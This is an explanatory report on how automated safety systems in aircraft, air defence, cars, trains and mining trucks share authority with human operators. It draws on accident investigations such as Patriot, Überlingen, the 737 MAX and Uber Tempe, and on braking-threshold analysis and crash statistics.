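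According to the Ministry, the crew launched the missile themselves, so a person made the decision. Hawley attributes both of that year's shootdowns to the Army's habit of switching to automatic and assuming that nothing more was needed. Whichever mode the battery was in, the crew accepted the computer's error.

Commanders then tried to add a consent step by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning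 only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, carrying out the order allowed the computer to fire. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The director could have aborted the missile until the last seconds of its flight but did not know there was any reason to. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and he doubts that the launch crew even knew they had hit an F/A-18.

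The computer's good record also made a veto hard to use well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during about 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot also fired on two friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,000 sorties but two of its 11 engagements. (*Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because it includes a US F-16 whose pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him.) A crew that has watched the computer classify thousands of friendly flights correctly has little reason to doubt it when it misclassifies one.

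The Board recommended more operator control. The Air Force had already gone further during the war by requiring its specific authorization for every Patriot shot after the second shootdown. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get authorization, so the rule in effect "took Patriot out of the fight", though luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

Consent also fails when the machine is right and the person is wrong. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *Machine Failing* recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacker. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads.

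A designer who counts consent or a veto as a safeguard therefore has to show that the operator has enough time, a source of information that does not contain the machine's error, and the training to use both. Hawley writes that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

### Letting the machine overrule the pilot

Hard turns can drain the blood from a fighter pilot's head until they pass out, and a pilot in cloud or darkness can lose track of which way is up. Either can lead the pilot to fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that a US defence safety council found the crash rate had stayed the same despite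 numerous ground-warning systems.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's projected path with a stored map of the terrain. Just before it would be too late to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot.

Its designers ranked three requirements, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. The first is to do no harm, so the system must not lose control of the aircraft or exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. The second is not to impede the pilot, who must still be able to fly low, release weapons and hold close formation. Avoiding a collision comes third. This order means accepting some crashes that a system that intervened more readily would prevent, because pilots can switch the system off, and then it prevents none. Lyons, Ho and colleagues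 (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that the absence of false alarms did most to earn the pilots' trust.

The second requirement also explains why Auto GCAS acts so late. Engineers asked pilots to fly towards terrain, pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rate their anxiety. They concluded from these flights that pilots would accept an automatic pull-up if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. That 1.5 seconds has to cover errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted flight path. Waiting also makes the pilot's intention clearer, because a pilot who meant to pull up would almost certainly have started by then.

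Auto GCAS restricts what the pilot can do once the manoeuvre has begun. Early tests allowed pilots to override the autopilot fully, and an override of just 0.3 seconds lost hundreds of feet of altitude, according to an engineer quoted in NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*. The production system therefore ignores the pilot's roll and yaw commands but lets the pilot pull harder. The pilot still has final authority, but cancelling the manoeuvre takes a deliberate action, either pressing a paddle switch on the stick or pushing the stick with a force of 19 pounds (about 85 newtons).

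Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably an earlier count. Both figures come from organizations that developed the system, and they leave out needless pull-ups. Still, some individual cases are hard to dispute. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada. The system activated at about 2,600 feet (790 metres) for one and 4,000 feet (1,220 metres) for the other, and both regained consciousness during the pull-up. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively.

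Airbus airliners limit the pilot continuously. Computers interpret the pilot's stick movements and, in normal operation, will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, load it beyond 2.5 g or raise the nose until the wings stall. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get the hardest climb the aircraft can safely make. On comparable aircraft, Boeing has preferred softer limits that a pilot can exceed by pulling harder.

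Both the benefit and the danger of Airbus's firm limits depend on sensors. In 2008, false readings led the computers of a Qantas A330 to pitch the nose down twice in level flight, injuring more than 100 people. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The computers withdrew the stall protection because they no longer had reliable data, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. A case study of pilots in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, concludes that different design philosophies carry different risks and that none is necessarily perfect.

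Engineers have also proposed automatic terrain recovery for airliners. In a Flight Safety Foundation article (2008), the warning-system engineer Don Bateman describes a design that would wait at least six to nine seconds after the "pull up" warning before taking over. When pilots asked whether he was taking control away from them, he said no, and that they could fly as they liked as long as they did nothing stupid. He accepted that the system needed a switch to disable it, but thought pilots would be right to distrust the system as long as it needed one. The test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS suggests that he was too pessimistic, at least about pilots who have watched the system work.

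### What an override should require

Cars mostly let the driver override the automation. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 failed to turn at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a street with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit.

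The driver told police that he passed out while using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Police also found a search on his phone about Full Self-Driving not being aggressive enough. A Tesla executive quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that the accelerator stayed pressed even after the crash. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, Covering Katy reports. The NTSB has published only preliminary findings and has not yet determined the probable cause.

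The pedal data suggest that the software did not choose the speed, and Fortune (2026) took them to suggest that it was not to blame. But the data do not settle whether a car should obey a fully pressed accelerator. The driver may want to go faster, may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or may be unconscious with a foot resting on it. A rule that always lets the human override the software treats all three cases as the same decision.

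An override should be easy when it makes the machine safer and harder when it removes a protection. A light touch on the brake should cancel cruise control. Full acceleration towards the end of a street, at more than twice the speed limit, should require some evidence that the driver is conscious and intends it. The car could ask for a second, separate press of the pedal, or limit the power if its camera shows that the driver's eyes are closed. The F-16 works roughly like this, since an unconscious pilot is unlikely to press the paddle switch. Some cars cut engine power if the driver floors the accelerator while stopped in front of a wall, though this would not have helped a car already moving at speed.

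A good argument against making the driver confirm is that someone stuck on a railway crossing needs full power immediately, and a camera may detect a wall that isn't there. Any delay will sometimes hurt a driver who was right, but a half-second delay, used only when the road ahead appears blocked, would do such drivers little harm. Ignoring the pedal altogether would be much harder to defend. The driver also needs to see which protections the override has suspended, and those protections should return once the driver releases the pedal.

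### Conflicting orders and hidden authority

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose units exchange data so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots carry out the instruction themselves. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the danger late and told the Tu-154 crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tu-154 crew followed the controller's instruction, the 757 crew followed the TCAS instruction, and the two aircraft collided as both descended. All 71 people on board died.

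The controller could not see what TCAS had advised, and he repeated his order to descend while TCAS was advising the Tu-154 crew to climb. The crew's manual described the controller's instructions as the more important safeguard and TCAS as an addition. International rules were unclear about which should prevail, although two Japan Airlines jets had almost collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict.

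The International Civil Aviation Organization then changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow TCAS even when it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to a TCAS instruction. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. If both crews had obeyed the controller, the aircraft would probably also have missed each other, because he had not told the 757 to descend. But TCAS should prevail in the last half minute because its data is fresher than the controller's radar picture and it coordinates both aircraft without waiting for a radio call.

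A rule about who prevails also fails when the human does not know that the machine has any authority. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. In October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain used the switch on his control wheel to bring the nose back up, but MCAS waited five seconds and pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people.

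Officially, pilots could always override MCAS, the software that could push down the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX. They could cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, as one crew did the day before the same aircraft crashed as Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the motor from driving the nose down, but MCAS bypassed that cut-out. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew who had been told about MCAS did cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

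The software could move the tail only a limited amount at a time, but it could do so repeatedly, which made its total authority far greater than the limit on each movement. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and stops working if they disagree. It acts only once for each steep-angle event, and it can never push harder than the pilot can counter with the control column alone. An assessor should therefore check the most a machine can do over a whole episode, and whether the person can still undo it at the end.

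### Sharing one steering wheel

All the rules so far pick a winner. Under haptic shared control ("haptic" means through touch), the driver and the machine both turn the steering wheel, and the wheel responds to the sum of their efforts:

total torque = driver's torque + machine's torque

Torque is turning force, measured in newton-metres. If a haptic steering system applies 2 newton-metres to the right and the driver applies 3 to the left, the wheel turns as if one person were applying 1 to the left. The driver can feel which way the machine is steering and overrule it by pushing harder, without using a switch. The designer sets the balance of authority by choosing how strongly the machine pushes as the car moves away from its intended path. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) uses Sheridan's distinction between sharing control, where human and computer act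 at the same time, as in haptic steering, and trading control, where one replaces the other, as when a Patriot operator switches to automatic mode.

In 2005, Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie had 11 people use a driving simulator with a motorized steering wheel that nudged them towards the middle of the lane. They followed the lane at least 30% more accurately than when they drove unaided. In one experiment they also needed to look at the road 29% less, and in another they reacted 18 milliseconds faster to a second task that involved locating sounds. Needing to look less gives an attentive driver some spare capacity, but it may also encourage a driver to look away.

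The usual objection is that drivers will either resist the machine or rely on it too much. In 2015 Sebastiaan Petermeijer, David Abbink and Joost de Winter found signs of both. Their 32 participants drove with no support, with two strengths of continuous guidance, and with two systems that pushed only when the car was more than half a metre from the middle of the lane. All four kinds of guidance prevented errors larger than 0.7 metres, and continuous guidance kept the car closest to the middle. But continuous guidance also made the drivers' steering forces more variable, which suggests that they sometimes pushed against it. When the experimenters switched the guidance off without warning, drivers steered worse for a short time if they had been using continuous guidance, but not if they had been using a system that pushed only beyond the half-metre limit.

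A machine that helps only near the limit gives up some accuracy but keeps the driver steering. That tradeoff seems safer, because the extra accuracy matters little in the middle of a lane and the driver may have to steer alone at any moment. But a simulator session is weak evidence of how months of use would change a driver's habits. Shared steering also depends on the driver holding the wheel, because otherwise only the machine's torque steers the car.

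### Choosing a rule

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed deciding how much to automate by considering the automation's reliability, the consequences of its failure, and its effects on the person's workload, awareness, complacency and skill. Hawley and colleagues recommend using these criteria for air defence. To decide the narrower question of who prevails, a designer can take each hazard in turn and first consider how much time there is to respond.

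The designer should compare the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act with the time between the first sign of the hazard and the last moment when action would help. If the person needs longer, requiring consent means the machine does nothing, and allowing a veto means it acts automatically, even if the manual gives the person the final decision. The designer should then choose openly between no action and automatic action. An F-16 pilot who has passed out cannot respond in time, so only an automatic recovery will help. If there is enough time, consent or a veto may be worth having.

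Who prevails should also depend on who has the better information at that moment and whether it comes from an independent source. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide, but their only information came from the computer that had already misidentified the aircraft. TCAS has better data than a controller about two aircraft that are seconds apart, while the controller knows more about traffic ten minutes away. The rule for who prevails can therefore change as the hazard gets closer, but everyone involved needs to know when it changes.

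Last comes the cost of a wrong action. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is right when it proposes to act, *M* the harm if it fails to act on a real hazard, and *W* the harm if it acts on a false one. Letting the machine act does less harm on average when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

For the F-16, *M* is a dead pilot and *W* is usually an unwanted pull-up, so the machine should prevail even if it is wrong fairly often. The Patriot's record shows why each type of hazard needs its own calculation. Patriot engaged ten tracks as ballistic missiles in 2003, and nine were real ballistic missiles. With *p* at 0.9, automatic fire was justified if a missed missile would do more than a ninth of the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. The only track it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate a probability reliably, but the British inquiry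 also thought the computer's criteria for such missiles were far too broad. The Army could have kept automatic fire for ballistic missiles and required independent confirmation for the rest.

The same steps apply to the earlier example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle, where there is too little time to wait for consent. A driver who is already steering into a free lane may have information the radar lacks, so the automatic braking should give way. A foot on the accelerator is much weaker evidence that the driver has seen the vehicle, and should not cancel the braking by itself.

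## Choosing between a warning and automatic braking

Nearly every car with automatic emergency braking also has a forward collision warning, so designers seldom choose between them. They decide how early the warning comes, how long the car then waits for the driver, and how strong the evidence must be before the car brakes by itself. Waiting gives the software better evidence and the driver a chance to act, but it leaves less distance for braking.

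### From detection to full braking

In the running example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second approaches a stopped vehicle 60 metres ahead. Its safety system goes through roughly six steps:

1. The radar or camera detects an object. A mistake here has no effect outside the computer.
2. Software classifies the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a road sign or something else, and predicts whether it will be in the car's path.
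3. Software estimates the time to collision, which is the seconds left before impact if neither party changes speed or direction. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives 60 ÷ 20, or 3 seconds.
4. The car warns the driver. A needless warning is annoying.
5. The car builds up pressure in the brakes, which saves a tenth of a second or two later, or it brakes lightly enough for the driver to feel it. Traffic behind can usually cope if there was no hazard.
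6. The car brakes fully. If there was no hazard, the car behind may run into it.

Each step needs more certainty than the one before because a mistake does more harm. In the inequality for deciding who should prevail, *W* (the harm of acting on a false hazard) grows with each step, so *p* (the probability that the hazard is real) must grow too. For real hazards, *p* usually does grow, because measurements improve as the car gets closer and harmless explanations are ruled out. For example, a vehicle that was about to turn off will have gone, and a driver who was about to brake will have braked.

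The harm from mistaken braking also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a second car follows 20 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes hard by mistake for half a second, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, the gap shrinks by about 5 metres before the second driver responds. If the first car brakes to a standstill, the second car hits it even if its brakes are just as good. A system that keeps checking its evidence and releases the brakes quickly can therefore start braking a little earlier.

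NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, separates two kinds of automatic braking. One acts when the driver has not responded to the warning, and the other adds force when the driver has pressed the brake pedal too gently. The second can safely act on weaker evidence, since the driver's braking already suggests that something is wrong.

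### The last moment to brake

A car moving at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in *v*/(2*a*) seconds, so this is the time to collision at which braking has to begin:

last moment to brake = *v* / (2*a*)

On a dry road, a good car can slow by about 8 metres per second every second. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react must get the warning 1.5 seconds before braking has to start.

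| Speed | Braking must begin | Distance left | Warning must come | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 1.3 s before impact | 25 m | 2.8 s before impact | 55 m |
| 72 mph (116 km/h) | 2.0 s before impact | 65 m | 3.5 s before impact | 113 m |

The car in the running example is travelling at 45 mph and 3 seconds from the stopped vehicle, which leaves about a quarter of a second for the first three steps. If the driver is reading a phone and needs 2.5 seconds to react, no warning can come early enough, and only automatic braking can stop the car in time.

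The problem is harder at higher speeds because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while radar and cameras provide poorer evidence about objects further away. At motorway speed, the car has to act on an object more than 100 metres away to leave the driver time to respond.

Braking that starts too late to prevent a crash can still make it survivable. A car that starts braking with half the distance it needs to stop loses half its energy of motion before impact, so at 72 mph it hits at about 51 mph. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives an example that assumes slightly stronger brakes. A car at 62 mph (100 km/h) has to start braking 146 feet (45 metres) before a stationary vehicle to avoid it. At 74 mph (119 km/h), a car that starts braking at the same point hits at about 39 mph (63 km/h). According to a crash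 study the NTSB cites, this reduces the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

Steering complicates the choice because it can work later than braking. Moving a car 2 metres sideways takes about 0.9 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, and this time barely depends on the car's speed. Above roughly 32 mph (51 km/h), a driver can therefore still swerve when it is too late to stop. In each of the two crashes the NTSB investigated, a driver just ahead of the Ford had swerved round the stationary vehicle, though one of these drivers then lost control and hit the barriers.

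To avoid interfering with a driver who is about to swerve, a manufacturer may delay full braking until neither braking nor swerving can prevent the crash. At 72 mph, that is about 0.9 seconds before impact, and the car then hits at more than 50 mph. The delay is hard to justify when the driver has shown no sign of steering. The car can measure the steering wheel's movement, so it can brake earlier for a driver who is doing nothing than for one who has started to turn.

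### Why most alarms can be false

Making the system more sensitive can make it act earlier, but it can also cause more false alarms. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba explained this tradeoff in 1997 using signal detection theory, which models a detector as measuring the strength of the evidence and raising an alarm when that strength passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer real threats but responds to more harmless objects. Only better sensors or software can reduce both kinds of error together.

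They combined this theory with the base rate, meaning how common real threats are among all the objects that the system checks. The probability that an alarm is true is

*P*(threat, given an alarm) = *b* × *H* / (*b* × *H* + (1 − *b*) × *F*)

where *b* is the base rate, *H* the share of real threats that trigger an alarm, and *F* the share of harmless objects that do. Suppose that 1 tracked object in 10,000 is a real threat and that the system catches 99% of threats, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A million objects then include 100 threats, of which the system catches 99. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms among the other 999,900 objects. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms, or 9%, are true.

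The table shows what happens if the designer raises the threshold without improving the sensors, assuming that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for threats and for harmless objects.

| Harmless objects that trigger an alarm | Threats caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million objects | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96 | 100 | 49% |
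| 1 in 100,000 | 88 | 10 | 90% |

A car can use a loose threshold for its warning and a strict one for its brakes. When an alarm has a 9% chance of being real, acting on it is worthwhile if missing a real hazard does more than ten times the harm of acting on a false one. This is surely true of a beep but less clear for emergency braking in dense traffic. But with the strict threshold, the brakes stay off in 12 of the 100 real emergencies. In most of those, the driver gets only a warning, and ten out of eleven such warnings have been false.

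Even the strict threshold is too loose for a production car. If the car checks 1,000 objects an hour, it brakes needlessly once every 100 hours, or about three times a year for someone who drives 300 hours a year. Real systems have to do far better, usually by requiring different sensors to agree or by waiting longer before braking.

Experiments support the worry that people stop responding to unreliable alarms. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms of differing reliability. About nine in ten participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true. This is sensible when responding takes effort and the alarm is the only information, but it is dangerous on a road, because a driver who responds to 9% of true warnings gets almost no benefit from them.

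However, drivers can usually look up and check whether a warning is right. In a 2007 simulator study, Monica Lees and John Lee found that warnings with no visible cause reduced drivers' trust and their responses, but unnecessary warnings that drivers could understand, such as one for a vehicle that turned out not to be in the way, did not. Field data from US air traffic control centres show a similar pattern. Wickens and colleagues reported in 2009 that nearly half of the conflict alerts they examined were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no less likely to respond. Those controllers could see the converging aircraft and had often dealt with them already. A designer who cannot remove all false alarms should therefore start with the ones drivers cannot explain, such as beeps under a bridge when the road is clear.

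False braking is harder to excuse than a false warning because the driver cannot ignore it. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas after 354 owners complained over nine months that their cars had braked suddenly with no apparent cause. It also began investigating 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints, six of which alleged collisions with minor injuries. Complaints are a poor measure of how often false braking happens, because most owners never write to a regulator and some misjudge why the car braked. But they show why manufacturers worry about braking for obstacles that aren't there as well as about failing to detect real vehicles.

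### Ford's thresholds

Ford explained its thresholds for warning and braking to the NTSB after two Mustang Mach-E cars running BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles in 2024. Emergency braking acts only when combined camera and radar data give high confidence that the object is a hazard. The warning requires less evidence and can sound on radar data alone if the object is moving. Adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so the car can still respond to a queue if its sensors detected the last vehicle slowing down.

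These choices follow from how radar works. It measures the speed of a moving object well, but overpasses, signs and bridge supports also produce strong stationary echoes. On a motorway, almost every stationary echo comes from something harmless, so ignoring them prevents many false alarms. Ford told the NTSB that the probability of choosing the wrong target rises with distance, and that sudden, needless braking would endanger surrounding traffic.

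A broken-down car also produces a stationary echo. In one of the crashes, in Philadelphia, the Ford was travelling at 72 mph and the combined sensors registered the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 13 metres away. The system's confidence was too low to trigger braking. It requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds, more than three seconds too late to help a driver. Ford said it would not expect current systems that combine radar and camera to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed at night.

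Ford's reasoning makes sense for each component but not for the whole car. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph (129 km/h). Between 65 and 80 mph, a driver can therefore have their hands off the wheel while the cruise control does not respond to never-moving vehicles and the emergency braking may not recognize them. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit, and drivers can use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off. The NTSB asked Ford to require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is running. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that base the maximum speed of partial automation on what the whole system can do.

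A manufacturer that has decided not to trust its sensors above a certain speed has little justification for encouraging drivers to relax above that speed. This is a reason to limit hands-free driving to 65 mph, even though the limit would not make the sensors better at night.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel and intervene in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down about six seconds before the impact. The NTSB reconstructed what the software registered.

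| Seconds before impact | Software's classification and prediction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | None |
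| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No change recorded | Operator turns the wheel |

The radar detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary.

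Uber introduced the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because it feared that false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take over. The operator heard nothing when the delay began. If the danger remained after the delay and the car could no longer avoid a crash within Uber's limits on braking, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

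The design delayed braking when the car had almost no time left to stop. Tempe police determined that the car could slow by about 9 metres per second every second on that road. At 43 mph (69 km/h), it therefore needed full braking about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop in time, and the delay began at 1.2 seconds. If the brakes had started then and taken 0.2 seconds to build up, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 14 mph (23 km/h) instead of 39 mph (63 km/h). But Uber also limited how abruptly the braking could increase, so even without the delay the car would have hit her at about 35 mph (56 km/h).

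When the delay began, the collision was 1.2 seconds away. Uber was relying on the operator to respond, but someone taken by surprise would need about 1.5 seconds. An operator who was watching the road might have acted earlier.

The fear of false alarms was reasonable in experimental software and may justify a pause before hard braking, but it does not justify withholding a warning. A warning while the system kept changing its classification, between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, would have given an operator who reacted in 1.5 seconds just enough time to stop. A threshold that loose would have produced many false alarms, but Uber employed the operator to check them.

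The Volvo also had its own automatic braking, which Uber's system switched off during tests. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, this was because the Volvo's radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allow even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

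### How trains and mining trucks divide the time

The same braking formula applies to trains, but the numbers are very different. A passenger train travelling at 160 km/h that slows by 0.7 metres per second every second needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop, so braking must begin about 32 seconds before the train would reach the stopping point at that speed. Allowing a few more seconds for the driver to react adds relatively little to those 32 seconds. In a car at 45 mph, allowing 1.5 seconds for the driver to react more than doubles the time the system needs.

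The European Train Control System (ETCS), a signalling standard, uses this long interval to give the driver several chances to brake. A computer on the train receives the point where the train must stop, then calculates a braking curve, which is the highest safe speed at each distance from that point. To ensure that the train stops in time, the computer assumes weaker brakes than the train usually has. It then works backwards from the curve to set earlier limits. The display first signals the driver to prepare to brake, then shows a falling permitted speed. At that speed, the driver has about four seconds before the computer would apply the normal service brake. A warning sounds if the driver exceeds the permitted speed and comes within about two seconds of automatic braking. If the service brake is not enough, the emergency brake follows.

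Adding more stages to a car's system would not be enough to reproduce this sequence. ETCS receives the stopping point from the signalling system and does not have to distinguish a stopped vehicle from a bridge support. Its main uncertainties are braking performance, the train's exact speed and position, and whether the driver will act. It cannot detect a lorry stuck on a level crossing unless other equipment reports it. Railways have largely avoided the false-alarm problem by keeping tracks clear and controlling who may enter them.

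Mines fall in between, because they control their roads but mix huge trucks with smaller vehicles and people on foot. *OpenAutonomy's EMESRT Level 9 in an Autonomous World (2025)* describes a nine-level scheme from the Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table, an industry group. Levels 1 to 6 cover measures such as site design, separating vehicles and training operators. Level 7 gives operators cameras, mirrors and displays to show them their surroundings, typically minutes before a possible incident. Level 8 alerts them when seconds remain. At level 9 the machine intervenes within milliseconds by slowing or stopping the truck.

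The response time in milliseconds doesn't include the time the truck takes to stop. If a loaded truck can slow by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop from 36 km/h (22 mph), so it must start braking 2.5 seconds before it would otherwise hit something. If the detector's range is only 20 metres, the truck can't stop in time at that speed, however fast the computer responds.

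On a driverless truck, nobody in the cab can respond to a level 8 alert. Level 9 then serves as a backup for the self-driving software, often with its own sensors. This restores some of the independence that Uber gave up when its system switched off the Volvo's own system. Level 9 still has to avoid stopping two trucks whenever they pass each other. Mines can mark the places where trucks normally pass or load, so that the system applies different thresholds there. This improves the base rate, because the system no longer treats every nearby truck as equally likely to be a hazard. A carmaker can do something similar with a map of bridges and signs, but the map won't include a car that has just broken down.

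### What warnings and automatic brakes prevent

Crash records suggest that a warning works much better when combined with automatic braking. A 2017 IIHS study by Cicchino compared police-reported rear-end crashes in 22 US states for cars with and without three kinds of system. It counted only crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead.

| System | Reduction in rear-end crashes | Reduction in those with injuries |
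|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 27% | 20% |
| Low-speed automatic braking, without a warning | 43% | 45% |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% | 56% |

Adding automatic braking to a warning reduced the crashes that remained by about a third. The low-speed system worked only up to 19 mph (30 km/h) and did not warn the driver beforehand, yet it did better than a warning alone. The differences between the rows are approximate because Cicchino compared different makes, and buyers who pay for optional safety equipment may drive more carefully. A 2022 study by a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA found a wider gap, with 16% fewer crashes for a warning alone and 49% fewer for a warning with automatic braking.

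These results favour automatic braking if a manufacturer can afford only one of the two functions. Warnings are still useful because they give a driver the chance to stop gently or steer, and the system can issue them on evidence that would not justify braking.

Pedestrians benefit less from automatic braking, which reduces crashes with them by 25% to 27%, according to IIHS estimates cited in NHTSA's 2024 rule. Cicchino found in 2022 that the benefit disappeared on unlit roads at night. This is a serious limitation because 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

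### The US standard and its deadline

Carmakers now fit automatic braking to nearly all new cars in the United States, so the debate is now about how well it must work. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a promise they made in 2016. The required standard was low. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph (16 km/h) in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h), or by 5 mph (8 km/h) in both. Many current systems perform much better.

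Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, is far more demanding. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, both warning and braking must work for vehicles ahead when the car is travelling above 10 km/h and below 145 km/h (6 to 90 mph). For pedestrians, the upper limit is 73 km/h (45 mph). In track tests, the car must stop without touching a stationary vehicle from any speed up to 80 km/h (50 mph) with no help from the driver. In tests from 70 to 100 km/h (43 to 62 mph), testers may also press the brake pedal one second after the warning. Other tests use a vehicle ahead that is moving more slowly or braking.

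That one second gives the driver less time to react than the 1.5 seconds used in the calculations above. At 100 km/h a car travels about 14 metres in the extra half second, so a system could pass with a warning that comes too late for many drivers. The tests also do not require a warning when adaptive cruise control is on, presumably because it may already be braking, but a driver who has been relying on it may need the warning most.

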